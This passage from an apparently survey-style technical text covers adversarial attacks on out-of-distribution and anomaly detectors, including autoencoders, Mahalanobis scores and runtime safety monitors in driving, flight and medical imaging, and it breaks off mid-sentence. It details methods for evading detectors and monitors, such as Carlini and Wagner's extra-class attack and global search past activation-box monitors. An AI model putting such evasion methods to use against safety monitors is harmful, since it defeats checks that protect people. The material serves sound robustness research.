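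Training on perturbed images flattens the density. For a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, Pope and colleagues show that each round of this training keeps the mean and multiplies the variance by a constant. Small changes to an image then affect its likelihood less, but real images also become less likely. Training on a mix of perturbed and unaltered images avoids most of that loss, with a score of 3.6 bits on unaltered images. The published results for the defended models cover only in-distribution images, so they don't show whether the models reject altered outliers. A flatter density could even make the models more likely to accept outliers.

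### Disguising an anomaly from an autoencoder

An autoencoder compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. If it has learned only from normal data, it should rebuild anything else badly. With A(x) for the rebuilt input, the detection score is

s(x) = −‖x − A(x)‖.

The attacker uses the gradient of the reconstruction error through the whole network to change an anomaly until the network reconstructs it well. The error compares the output with the altered input, so the attack has to update both at every step.

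*Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2020) studied this attack on sensor data from an industrial testbed, where the anomalies were periods of physical sabotage. An intruder who can also alter the sensor readings could make the sabotage look like normal operation.

The APAE defence is based on the distance d(x) from an input x to the nearest output the decoder can produce. By the triangle inequality, moving x by a distance ε changes d(x) by at most ε. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image by 1.74, so d(x) can fall by at most 1.74. This limit does not apply to an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error, because its encoder picks a code in one pass without finding the nearest output, and a small change to the input can produce a very different code. APAE therefore improves the code by gradient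 descent before measuring the error. It also rescales the error of each feature, because an autoencoder reconstructs some features badly even in normal data.

Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, re-tested APAE and other autoencoders with PGD attacks that raise the error of normal images and lower that of anomalies. They treated each class in turn as normal and the rest as anomalies. The radius was 25/255 for handwritten digits, 16/255 for pictures of clothing and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a plain autoencoder, the same network after adversarial training on normal images, and PrincipaLS, their own defence:

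| Images | Detector | No attack | Both attacked | Normal attacked | Anomalies attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Plain | 96.4 | 5.1 | 16.7 | 93.9 |
| Digits | Adversarial training | 96.1 | 35.7 | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| Digits | PrincipaLS | 97.3 | 70.6 | 90.5 | 88.1 |
| Clothing | Plain | 89.2 | 8.8 | 28.4 | 78.8 |
| Clothing | Adversarial training | 89.0 | 36.8 | 65.6 | 67.7 |
| Clothing | PrincipaLS | 90.9 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 78.1 |
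| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 55.0 | 3.4 | 11.1 | 33.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 54.6 | 14.5 | 30.9 | 32.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | PrincipaLS | 57.7 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.7 |

On digits, altering anomalies to look normal hardly affected the plain autoencoder's detection, while altering normal images to look anomalous ruined it. This may be because the autoencoder's output always lies in M. Whatever the encoder does, the error of an altered anomaly can't fall below d(x) − ε, where d(x) is the original image's distance from M and ε is the largest alteration allowed. The error of an altered normal image has no similar upper limit, because the alteration can make the network reconstruct it as almost anything.

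Adversarial training reduced the digit detector's AUROC against disguised anomalies from 93.9% to 75.3%. Lo and colleagues attribute the drop to training only on perturbed normal images, the only kind available when there are no anomalies to train on. ATOM had the opposite gap because its training perturbed outliers but not normal images.

The earlier defences did badly when the attack changed both normal and anomalous inputs. APAE's AUROC fell from 92.5% to 10.4% on digits and from 86.1% to 17.4% on clothing. Its original evaluation included only attacks on anomalies, which even the plain autoencoder withstood on digits.

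ARAE, from Salehi's group, trains an autoencoder on images that an attack has altered to push their codes away from those of the originals. It was designed mainly to improve ordinary detection, and its original robustness test altered only normal images. Under the two-sided attack, its AUROC fell from 96.5% to 13.3% on digits, from 90.1% to 26.2% on clothing and from 57.8% to 8.7% on CIFAR-10. Attacking the code is much less effective than attacking the reconstruction error directly. On digits, the plain autoencoder's AUROC was 77.3% under the attack on the code and 5.1% under the direct attack.

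### PrincipaLS: throwing away most of the code

PrincipaLS limits what the encoder can pass on to the decoder. In the tested network, the code is a grid of 16 positions with a long list of numbers at each. Two learned projections shrink it:

1. Replace the list at each position with a multiple of one fixed list, which leaves a single number per position.
2. Describe the resulting 16 numbers as a combination of eight fixed patterns, which leaves eight numbers in all.
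3. Expand the eight numbers back to the full grid and pass it to the decoder.

The fixed lists and patterns come from principal component analysis of the normal class, updated during training. An attacker can change only the eight numbers, and almost any values for them produce something like a normal image. An autoencoder for the digit 8 therefore rebuilds a perturbed 3 as an 8, and the reconstruction error stays high.

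On digits, adversarial training alone gave an AUROC of 35.7% under attack. Adding the first projection raised it to 56.6%, and adding both raised it to 70.6%. The module removes too much information for use in a classifier. Adding it to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 83.3% to 36.0%. More varied normal data also weaken the defence. With two digits as the normal classes instead of one, PrincipaLS had an AUROC of 95.4% without an attack and 41.2% under attack.

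Lo and colleagues tried two attacks designed for PrincipaLS. One added a term that keeps the code the same before and after the projections, and the other added a term that pushes the projected code away from its original value. Both were weaker than plain PGD, and increasing the weight on the extra term weakened them further. This is weak evidence of robustness, since the extra terms pulled the search away from the error that decides the outcome. It is more reassuring that the projections are ordinary matrix operations with usable gradients. The 70.6% is still only an upper limit, and the CIFAR-10 figures are of little use in judging the defence because that detector was barely better than chance before the attack.

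### Industrial and diffusion-based detectors

Attacks of this kind also work outside image benchmarks. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) hid anomalies from detectors based on autoencoders, recurrent networks and convolutional networks. They ran the attacks in real time on a physical industrial testbed.

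Newer inspection systems use much better features, but attacks still greatly reduce their performance. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) considers attacks on both normal and defective items. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a defended detector on MVTec-AD, the photographs of industrial products on which RODEO did poorly. At 8/255, 20 steps of PGD reduced its AUROC from 97.7% to 76.2%.

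A stronger attack reduced it to 67.1%. This attack followed the gradient through every part of the defence, averaged over its random sampling, and replaced a discrete step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. The ordinary attack had left the score nine points higher, which shows how much such attacks can overstate the robustness of a system with random or discrete parts. On two other collections, the stronger attack left AUROCs of 62.5% and 55.4%.

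The same difficulty is greater with diffusion models, which rebuild an image over many denoising steps. Each step starts from the previous step's output, so the exact gradient of the final error has to be computed back through all of them. Storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory, although an attacker can recompute them instead. An attack that uses only some of the steps follows an approximate gradient and may stall, but if it succeeds, the altered image still exposes a real failure of the detector.

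*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) attacked detectors that use diffusion reconstruction to recognise AI-generated images. The attacker knows both the detector and the diffusion model, and changes a fake image until the detector labels it real. The detectors were highly vulnerable, so a long chain of denoising steps is not a defence in itself. However, these detectors look for traces of an image generator rather than unfamiliar content. A limited search found no attack from 2025 or 2026 that followed the gradient through the whole sampling process of a diffusion-based OOD detector.

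### One density per class

A generative classifier learns a separate density for each class and picks the class under which the input is most likely. It can reject an input that is unlikely under every class. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) presents ABS, a generative classifier built from ten variational autoencoders, one per digit.

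ABS does not trust an encoder to find the code at test time. For each digit it tries 8,000 random codes, takes the best and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. This is the same idea as in APAE, with a much more thorough search. The result is an estimate ℓ_c(x) of the log-likelihood under class c, which becomes a class probability through

p(y|x) = ( e^{αℓ_y(x)} + η ) / Σ_c ( e^{αℓ_c(x)} + η ).

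The constant α sets the scale, and η makes the probabilities nearly uniform when every class is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that η is 1 and that the exponential is 0.01 for the leading digit and 0.0001 for each of the other nine. The confidence would be 92% without η, but is 10.1% with it. For a real digit whose leading exponential is 100 and whose other nine are close to zero, the confidence with η is 92%.

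Schott and colleagues started from noise and searched for images that a model would classify as a chosen digit with at least 90% probability. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both gave high confidence to unrecognisable images, while ABS gave no confident predictions far from the data. The comparison is visual and has no AUROC. It may also favour ABS, because the model's internal search blocks the exact gradients that the attack would normally use.

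A bound in the paper supports the result independently of any attack. Let d_c be the distance from x to the nearest image that the model of class c can generate, and σ the fixed width of the model's pixel noise. If an attacker moves x by at most ε, and ε is smaller than d_c, then

ℓ_c(x + δ) ≤ constant − (d_c − ε)² / 2σ².

Schott and colleagues use the bound to certify the labels of digits, for changes with an average length of 0.69. The bound also applies to outliers. If an outlier is far from everything the ten models can generate, a small change cannot make it likely under any of them. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the nearest image, because missing a closer one makes the computed ceiling too low.

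ABS protects against changes that are small in Euclidean distance, as the formula suggests. Against attacks of Euclidean length 1.5 on real digits, ABS kept 80% accuracy and the adversarially trained network kept 35%. Against l-infinity attacks of radius 0.3, which can change each pixel by up to 0.3 and so reach a Euclidean length of 8.4, ABS kept 8% and the adversarially trained network kept 88%. A version of ABS that first turns every pixel black or white kept 77% against the same l-infinity attacks.

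### Why the idea breaks down on photographs

Schott and colleagues reached only 54% accuracy in a preliminary CIFAR-10 experiment. Fetaya and colleagues did better with flows that have one Gaussian per class. Their basic version reached 56.8% accuracy at 3.47 bits per dimension. Adding a classification loss raised accuracy to 83.2% but also increased the bits per dimension by 0.07.

High accuracy did not make the likelihood sensitive to the class. A log-likelihood lead of 14 nats over each of the other classes is enough to give one class among ten a probability of 99.999%. Log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images run to thousands of nats and vary between images by far more than 14. A threshold on the likelihood therefore cannot distinguish an image paired with the wrong label from one paired with the right label.

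The researchers then tried to alter ID images so that the classifier would mislabel them but the likelihood threshold would still accept them. A gradient attack succeeded on at most 6% of the CIFAR-10 images. The boundary attack, which uses no gradients, starts from a real image of the wrong class and moves towards the target image while the detector keeps accepting the result. It succeeded on all of the CIFAR-10 images with changes of Euclidean length at most 33/255, so the gradient attack's low success rate reflected a weakness in the attack itself.

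This walk works because a blend of two photographs can have a higher likelihood than the photographs themselves. Fetaya and colleagues found this with CIFAR-10 images, whereas blends of two digits were far less likely than the digits. Blending photographs lowers their contrast, which is also what raised the log-likelihood by 1,152 nats in the Gaussian example.

The same attack succeeded on 0% of digits, but this does not show that the detector was robust. A boundary attack that ignored the detector got past it on 43% and 36% of digits for the two models tested. An attack that accounts for the detector should do at least as well, so the modified attack must have got stuck.

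Fetaya and colleagues also prove, using an example from high-dimensional geometry, that an almost perfect model can be open to attack. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 takes up only about 5 parts in 10^14 of the volume of a ball of radius 1.01. So few data fall in the inner ball that a model can be wrong about it with almost no loss in likelihood, yet every point in the thin outer shell is within 0.01 of it. In the construction, nearly half of all inputs lie in the shell. Moving one of them into the inner ball makes the model confidently assign the wrong class and raises the input's likelihood.

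### Failures of the score and failures of the network

Low-contrast images would still have a high density under a more accurate network. In the Gaussian example, the density is exact, yet it is higher for a blank image than for a typical one. The remedy is a different score, such as one that also flags inputs with unusually high likelihood. An attacker would then aim for a likelihood in the normal range instead of the maximum.

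Distance to the nearest image a model can generate is a sounder score, since an attack can change it by at most the length of the perturbation. The collapse of the plain digit autoencoder therefore came largely from its encoder, a weakness that the thorough search in ABS addresses. However, at 25/255, a change to one of the enlarged digits can have a length of 3.1, which may be enough to disguise an anomaly even when the distance is calculated exactly. If the decoder can also generate anomalies, their distance is close to zero even without an attack, which is probably the problem with CIFAR-10.

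Pope and colleagues' results for Glow show both causes. Under an exact Gaussian density, doubling the size of the attack can at most quadruple the loss of log-likelihood. On CIFAR-10, the loss grew about 3.7-fold when the attack doubled from 1/255 to 2/255, which a steep but exact density could explain. The next two doublings increased the loss 30-fold and then more than 6,000-fold. For a Glow trained on bedrooms, each doubling up to 8/255 only about doubled the loss, so the much faster growth on CIFAR-10 probably reflects instability in that network.

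## Adversarial examples treated as out-of-distribution inputs

An adversarial example is usually an in-distribution (ID) image that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. A CIFAR-10 classifier may give a confident wrong label both to an altered photograph of a dog and to an unaltered photograph of a chimpanzee, which is not one of its classes. Karunanayake and colleagues point out that a single detector that rejects both kinds of input would need less computation than two separate defences and be easier to maintain and secure.

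The best reason to expect an out-of-distribution detector to catch adversarial examples is that an attack on the classifier only has to raise the logit of a wrong class above the others. An image of a dog altered to be classified as a truck doesn't need the combination of features that real trucks have. It may therefore land in a part of feature space that contains no training images, as unfamiliar images often do, even if the classifier is almost certain that it shows a truck.

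### Class Gaussians in feature space

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built the Mahalanobis detector on this idea. They take a finished classifier and compute the features f(x) of every training image. For each class c they record the average μ_c. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how features spread and correlate around their class averages. The score is

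M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each displacement relative to the normal spread in its direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a displacement of 0.5 lowers the score by 0.25 along the first and by 25 along the second.

Fitting Gaussians to the features has some theoretical support. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the quadratic terms cancel when classes are compared, and the class probabilities have the same form as a softmax layer's output. This doesn't prove that a trained network's features are Gaussian, but when Lee and colleagues labelled images by the nearest class average, they got about the same accuracy as with the softmax layer.

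The full detector also perturbs the input slightly before scoring it, as ODIN does, and combines the weighted scores of several layers. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and images of house numbers as the OOD data, the last layer's score alone had an FPR95 of 45.5%. Adding the perturbation reduced this to 7.7%, combining layers reduced it to 8.6%, and doing both reduced it to 3.6%. The FPR95 was 67.5% for plain confidence and 13.5% for ODIN.

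For adversarial examples, the researchers compared their detector with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which looks at how the distances to an image's nearest neighbours grow. They used four attacks on the classifier. FGSM takes a single gradient step and BIM takes many small ones. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and CW balances the size of the change against its effect. The table gives AUROC, in per cent, for telling altered CIFAR-10 images from unaltered ones:

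| Attack | LID, tuned on the same attack | Mahalanobis, tuned on the same attack | LID, tuned on FGSM | Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.69 | 99.94 | 99.69 | 99.94 |
| BIM | 96.28 | 99.57 | 95.38 | 98.91 |
| DeepFool | 88.51 | 91.57 | 71.86 | 78.06 |
| CW | 82.23 | 95.84 | 77.53 | 93.90 |

The Mahalanobis detector detected unseen attacks well, except for DeepFool. The same design can detect both adversarial and out-of-distribution images, but its settings transfer less well between the two tasks. Choosing the layer weights with FGSM images instead of house numbers raised the FPR95 on house numbers from 3.6% to 24.2%, and from 8.1% to 58.1% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Evidently, the best layers for detecting adversarial images are not always the best for detecting out-of-distribution ones.

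### Sixteen detectors against attacks on the classifier

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, checked how far the idea extends to other scores. They attacked several classifiers without regard to any detector and gave the altered images to 16 post-hoc detectors. PGD could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. These are AUROC values in per cent for six of the detectors:

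| Score | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 43.62 | 86.85 | 4.08 | 60.76 |
| Energy | 39.61 | 84.71 | 0.12 | 63.79 |
| ODIN | 33.25 | 83.99 | 0.91 | 65.46 |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.18 | 85.84 | 55.74 | 58.09 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.48 | 79.60 | 99.95 | 49.18 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.70 | 85.75 | 95.23 | 65.11 |

Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate and credit only the two Mahalanobis scores with partial success. The energy score's 0.12% means that it rated nearly every altered ImageNet photograph as more familiar than nearly every unaltered one. The Mahalanobis score separated the same images almost perfectly but did no better than chance against DeepFool.

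An invented example suggests why. Suppose two classes differ in one feature, with averages of 0 and 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and an image starts at 0. PGD keeps changing the image long after the label has flipped and might take the feature to 15. The classifier's confidence in the second class is then almost 100%, but the image is 9 standard deviations from that class's average, which adds 81 to the squared distance. DeepFool stops just past the midpoint, at 3.1. The confidence is only 65%, so a confidence threshold may catch the image, but the squared distance grows by just 8.4. With 512 features, the squared distances of ordinary images average 512 and have a standard deviation of 32, so an increase of 8.4 is too small to stand out.

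An attacker who knows about the detector would stop at 6, where the classifier still predicts the wrong class with full confidence and the feature has the value that the detector scores as most normal. The high AUROCs against PGD therefore depend on PGD going past that point.

### Ten detectors and attacks made for them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already tested ten detectors of adversarial examples, from seven papers, against attackers who take the detector into account. Three used a second neural network or an extra "adversarial" class. Three used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Two compared statistical distributions, one randomly switched off units and watched whether the prediction changed, and one blurred the image.

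"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" evaluates ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first does not know that a detector exists, the second knows it completely, and the third knows its type but not its parameters. Even against the first attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, because the attack was stronger than those in the original tests.

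Their attack on the classifier looks for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ ),

where Z_i is the logit of class i, t is the class the attacker wants and κ sets how decisively t must win. The constant c balances a small change against a successful one.

To defeat a second network as well, Carlini and Wagner turned the detector into one more class. If D(x) is positive when the detector calls x adversarial, the extra logit is

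(D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_j(x).

As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class has the highest logit exactly when the detector flags the input. The attacker then runs the usual attack on the enlarged classifier. An input that gives the target class t the highest logit fools both the original classifier and the detector. Against one such detector of altered digits, the attack always succeeded, and the average length of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

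Of the ten detectors, kernel density estimation was the most similar to the Mahalanobis detector. It measures how densely the training images of the predicted class surround an image's last-layer features. On CIFAR-10 it failed without any special attack, because 80% of the altered images had a higher density than the originals. It did better on digits, where Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial example, then added a penalty that fell to zero once the density exceeded that of half the training images. This fooled the detector, but the average change grew to 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing.

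Switching off random units was the most effective defence. It still detected 60% of the altered images in the first attack. The researchers traced the attack's failure to their objective, whose parts varied so much in size that no value of the weighting constant c could balance them. They replaced it with the ordinary loss averaged over several networks, each with random units switched off. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, so the first result had made the detector look far more robust than it was. On CIFAR-10, the change to the image had to be five times as large as without the defence, but it was still invisible.

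Five of the detectors gave no extra robustness against the second attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. Secrecy hardly helped either, as an attacker who trained a copy on separate images still succeeded 98% of the time against the detector with an extra class.

### The Mahalanobis detector under attack

Lee et al. published a year later and tested their detector only on fixed attacks. Chen et al. and Fort later attacked the detector's score, and each brought its AUROC below chance on CIFAR images with changes of only 1/255.

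Those experiments measured how far an attacker can move the score, but did not require the classifier to mislabel an ID image at the same time. Requiring both should add little difficulty. Lee and colleagues found that the nearest class average predicts the label about as well as the softmax layer does, so if an attacker moves the features of a dog image towards the average for trucks, the label changes and the score ends up high. A detector that checks several layers gives the attacker more features to match, but all of its parts are differentiable, so the attacker can still use gradients.

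Karunanayake and colleagues describe an attack by Kaya's group that makes the features of altered images statistically similar to those of clean images at every layer of the network, because images that look normal at one layer may stand out at another. The attack evaded four detectors of adversarial examples, two detectors of dataset shift and one OOD detector. An energy detector had an FPR95 of 95% against changes of up to 0.01.

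### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Attacks defeat detectors one at a time. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result that applies to all of them. He treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either names a class or rejects the input. The system is robust on an image x at radius ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. From any such system, he builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2:

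1. Run the system on the input. If it names a class, output that class.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and output the class it names there.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the system is robust on a dog photograph at 8/255 and an attacker changes the photograph by at most 4/255. If the system accepts the altered image, its label must be "dog", because the image is within 8/255 of the original. If the system rejects the altered image, the search will find an accepted image within 4/255 of it, because the original is one such image. Any image the search finds is at most 8/255 from the original, so its label must also be "dog". The new classifier therefore labels the altered photograph correctly in both cases.

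The argument resembles a rule for error-correcting codes, by which a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct about half as many. The argument also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects an input whenever some image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a dog by up to ε and the classifier labels the result "truck". The halfway point is within ε/2 of both images, so the classifier labels it "dog" and the detector rejects the altered image. The detector also rejects any unaltered image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2.

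Both constructions are impractical because searching a ball in 3,072 dimensions takes far too long. But the resulting classifier needs no data or training beyond what the detector needed. Tramèr argues that a lack of data, not computing power, limits robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but does far worse on new ones. A highly robust detector would therefore amount to an unrecognized breakthrough in robust classification.

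He checked 14 published detectors against the best robust classifiers of the time. From each paper's figures, he estimated the share of images handled safely by subtracting the false alarms, missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary errors from 100%. For 12 of the 14, the result implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Lee and colleagues' figures implied at least 81% at a radius of 20/255, while the best classifier reached 59% at 10/255. Another CIFAR-10 detector, from Miller's group, implied 75% for changes of Euclidean length 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that length.

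Such a comparison is a reason for suspicion but not a refutation. The theorem does not limit how robust a system can be, and robust classification is presumably possible, since people easily recognise slightly altered images. It shows only that detection can be no more robust than classification, apart from the factor of two and any gain that extra computation may bring. The results for certified systems, which weak attacks cannot inflate, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier in the comparison was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255, and the certified detector was robust on 37% at 8/255.

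The theorem also does not cover OOD images such as the chimpanzee, because its proof requires an original image that the system accepts and labels correctly, and an OOD image has no correct label. Robustness around outliers can therefore be easier to achieve than robustness around ID images. GOOD, for example, certifies low confidence around outliers but does not certify any labels.

### Accept or reject an altered familiar image?

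Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept a slightly altered image of a dog. Chen and colleagues hold that a change too small to affect the content leaves the image in-distribution, so rejecting it is an error. Lee and colleagues count accepting it as an error. The same detector can therefore score well on robustness under one convention and badly under the other.

Meinke and colleagues think that whether an adversarially altered image is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the alteration. A change that resembles ordinary camera noise leaves a dog photograph in-distribution, while a pattern no camera would produce makes it so atypical that it is arguably OOD. This distinction is reasonable, but it gives no rule for the cases in between.

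Lorenz and colleagues start from the definition used by Chen and colleagues and add that the classifier's attention must differ between the original and the altered image. They measure attention with Grad-CAM, which maps the regions that most influenced a prediction. This condition does little to settle which images qualify, because almost any change will alter such a map slightly, and for many DeepFool images they found very similar maps before and after the attack. Their definition also fits poorly with their benchmark, which gives detectors credit for rejecting adversarial examples even though the definition describes them as altered versions of ID data.

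The survey by Karunanayake and colleagues resolves the conflict by dividing the field in two. In "robust OOD detection", the attacker targets the detector, which should accept altered ID images and pass them to the classifier. In "unified robustness", the attacker targets the classifier, and the system should either label the altered image correctly or reject it. This division sorts the literature well, but a deployed detector receives only an image and cannot identify which component the attacker targeted. One altered image may also target both.

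Tramèr's criterion avoids the difficulty by counting both a correct label and a rejection as success. It suits a system in which acting on a wrong label is the main danger. But a system can meet the criterion even if an attacker can trigger unlimited rejections, which could be serious for a car that has to respond to a stop sign. If rejections are harmful, the system has to accept altered ID images and its classifier has to label them correctly.

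### RATIO: robust labels and robust rejection

*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduces RATIO. Like ALOE, RATIO trains classifiers on perturbed in-distribution images and perturbed outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, but it limits the Euclidean length of each perturbation.

For CIFAR-10 the training radius was 1.0 for outliers and either 0.25 or 0.5 for ID images. Spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, a change of length 0.5 alters each by about 0.009. The researchers measured accuracy with AutoAttack, and attacked the confidence on OOD images using Auto-PGD with 100 steps and five restarts. All figures are in per cent, and the last column covers attacks on OOD images only:

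| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy, attacked (0.5) | AUROC | AUROC, attacked (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 8.7 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 81.9 |
| Perturbed ID images only (0.5) | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 57.4 |
| RATIO (0.25) | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 |
| RATIO (0.5) | 91.1 | 73.3 | 95.6 | 83.6 |

The two kinds of training helped each other. RATIO with the smaller radius matched the accuracy under attack of the network trained only on perturbed ID images, lost less accuracy on unperturbed images and detected attacked outliers much better. The ACET network was never trained on perturbed ID images but still labelled 52.3% of them correctly. Augustin and colleagues suggest that training on perturbed outliers teaches a network to ignore meaningless patterns wherever they appear.

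Perturbed ID images also made training more reliable. ACET failed on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, where the training attack seemed to stop working partway through, so its row in the table comes from a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100 it failed with both networks. RATIO trained without these failures. This fits the erratic results that Meinke and colleagues later had with ACET, and is some evidence that ALOE's treatment of ID images would make its training more stable than ATOM's.

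CIFAR-100 was harder for RATIO too. With the smaller training radius, RATIO's accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 81.5% for a standard classifier, and fell to 42.4% under attack. Its AUROC fell from 86.9% to 54.5%. RATIO was also weak on CIFAR-10 under a different limit on the attacker. When every pixel value could change by up to 8/255, accuracy under attack was only 29.2% with the smaller training radius and 37.7% with the larger one.

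The work on RATIO also helps to judge how large a "slight" change can be. The researchers altered images to raise robust classifiers' confidence in a chosen class. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, recognisable features of that class began to appear when the change had a length of only 1.0. They therefore question whether a classifier should have to withstand longer changes, which may alter what the image shows.

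None of these tests measured how often RATIO both mislabels an altered ID image and accepts it. Tramèr's reverse construction gives an idea of what rejection could add. If 70.5% were the true robust accuracy at 0.5, an exhaustive search would turn the classifier into a system that, for at least 70.5% of images, either correctly labels or rejects any version altered by up to 1.0. But it would correctly label only 70.5% of unaltered images, down from 93.5%.

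## Detectors used as runtime monitors in driving, flight and medicine

A runtime monitor is a detector that runs alongside a perception model, checks its inputs or internal activations, and hands control to a fallback when they look unfamiliar. A car or an aircraft needs a fallback because it still has to act in the next second after rejecting a camera image. The fallback may be a simpler controller, a full stop or a person.

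*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) tests a monitor and the emergency braking it triggers on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, which must stay below 6 metres. The monitor is an autoencoder trained only on images from clear mornings, so its reconstruction error rises in heavy weather, and the aircraft then brakes to a stop. More than 80% of the runs in which the monitor triggered braking would otherwise have ended in failure, and needless braking was very rare. The test did not include an attacker.

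### Missed alarms and false alarms

When a monitor wrongly accepts an input, it misses an alarm and the fallback never starts. Wrong rejections are false alarms. One may cause only a needless stop, but a series could halt a car in moving traffic or send every scan to a radiologist. People may also start to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

False alarms are a problem even without an attacker. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a false alarm rate of 1% as unacceptable for autonomous driving. At ten images per second, that rate would cause one false alarm every ten seconds on average. The usual FPR95 threshold, which has a 5% false alarm rate, would cause one every two seconds.

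A threshold that avoids false alarms also catches fewer unfamiliar inputs. Suppose, as an invented example, that familiar and unfamiliar images have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width and that the AUROC is 95%:

| False alarms per image | Average time between false alarms | Unfamiliar images caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 seconds | 75% |
| 0.1% | 100 seconds | 22% |
| 0.001% | 2.8 hours | 2.6% |

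In the middle row, an attack that lowered the AUROC only to 80% would cut the share caught from 22% to 3%. A monitor can therefore catch almost nothing even when its AUROC under attack is well above chance.

### Monitors that record activations

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor built by running the training images through a trained network and recording which neurons are on for each image. In operation, the monitor warns if the current pattern doesn't resemble any recorded one. A related design records the lowest and highest value of each neuron and rejects an input if any neuron's value falls outside its recorded range.

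Cheng widens the box to reduce false alarms. For each training image, interval bound propagation bounds the values each neuron could take if the input changed by up to Δ, and the box covers all these ranges. If a neuron's values ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 in training and the bounds widen this range to 0.1–1.1, the monitor accepts 1.0. No input within Δ of a training image can then set off an alarm. On a laboratory race track, this reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as well as before.

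The proof covers only false alarms, and the wider box makes it easier for an attacker to cause a missed alarm. The proof also applies only to inputs close to a training image, and a new camera image rarely has pixel values that close, even before anyone alters it. Cheng's method can measure closeness at a later layer instead, but Δ then no longer directly limits pixel changes.

*Hack The Box* (Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar, 2021) tests box monitors against an attacker who knows the network and the boxes. The attacker looks for the smallest change to an image that moves its activations into or out of a box without changing the predicted class, with no fixed limit on the size of the change. In one test, the classifiers had learned only two or three handwritten digits, and the other digits were unfamiliar. Two optimisers that searched only near the starting image failed on these classifiers. A global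 search called SHGO had the highest success rate, mostly preserved the digit's shape and took a few minutes.

They also altered 100 digits with standard attacks that targeted only the classifier. Most of the resulting images fooled both the classifier and the monitor, though the monitor caught more of them when it used two or three smaller boxes per class. In a further test, the researchers ran SHGO on 300 images from a one-step gradient attack and got all of them past the monitor. They had dropped the requirement that the label stay wrong, so some of these images may have returned to their correct class, and the 100% success rate applies only to the monitor.

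SHGO uses no gradients, although the attacker here could compute them. PGD does use gradients and should scale better to large images. A suitable penalty for it would be the distance by which each activation lies outside its range.

### Hiding altered scans from a detector

Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, studied three diagnostic classifiers. One detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and one identifies the cause of a brain haemorrhage from CT scans. Ordinary attacks on such classifiers are unusually easy to detect, and the researchers explain why. For a two-class network under attack towards class 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to feature i in the layer before the output is

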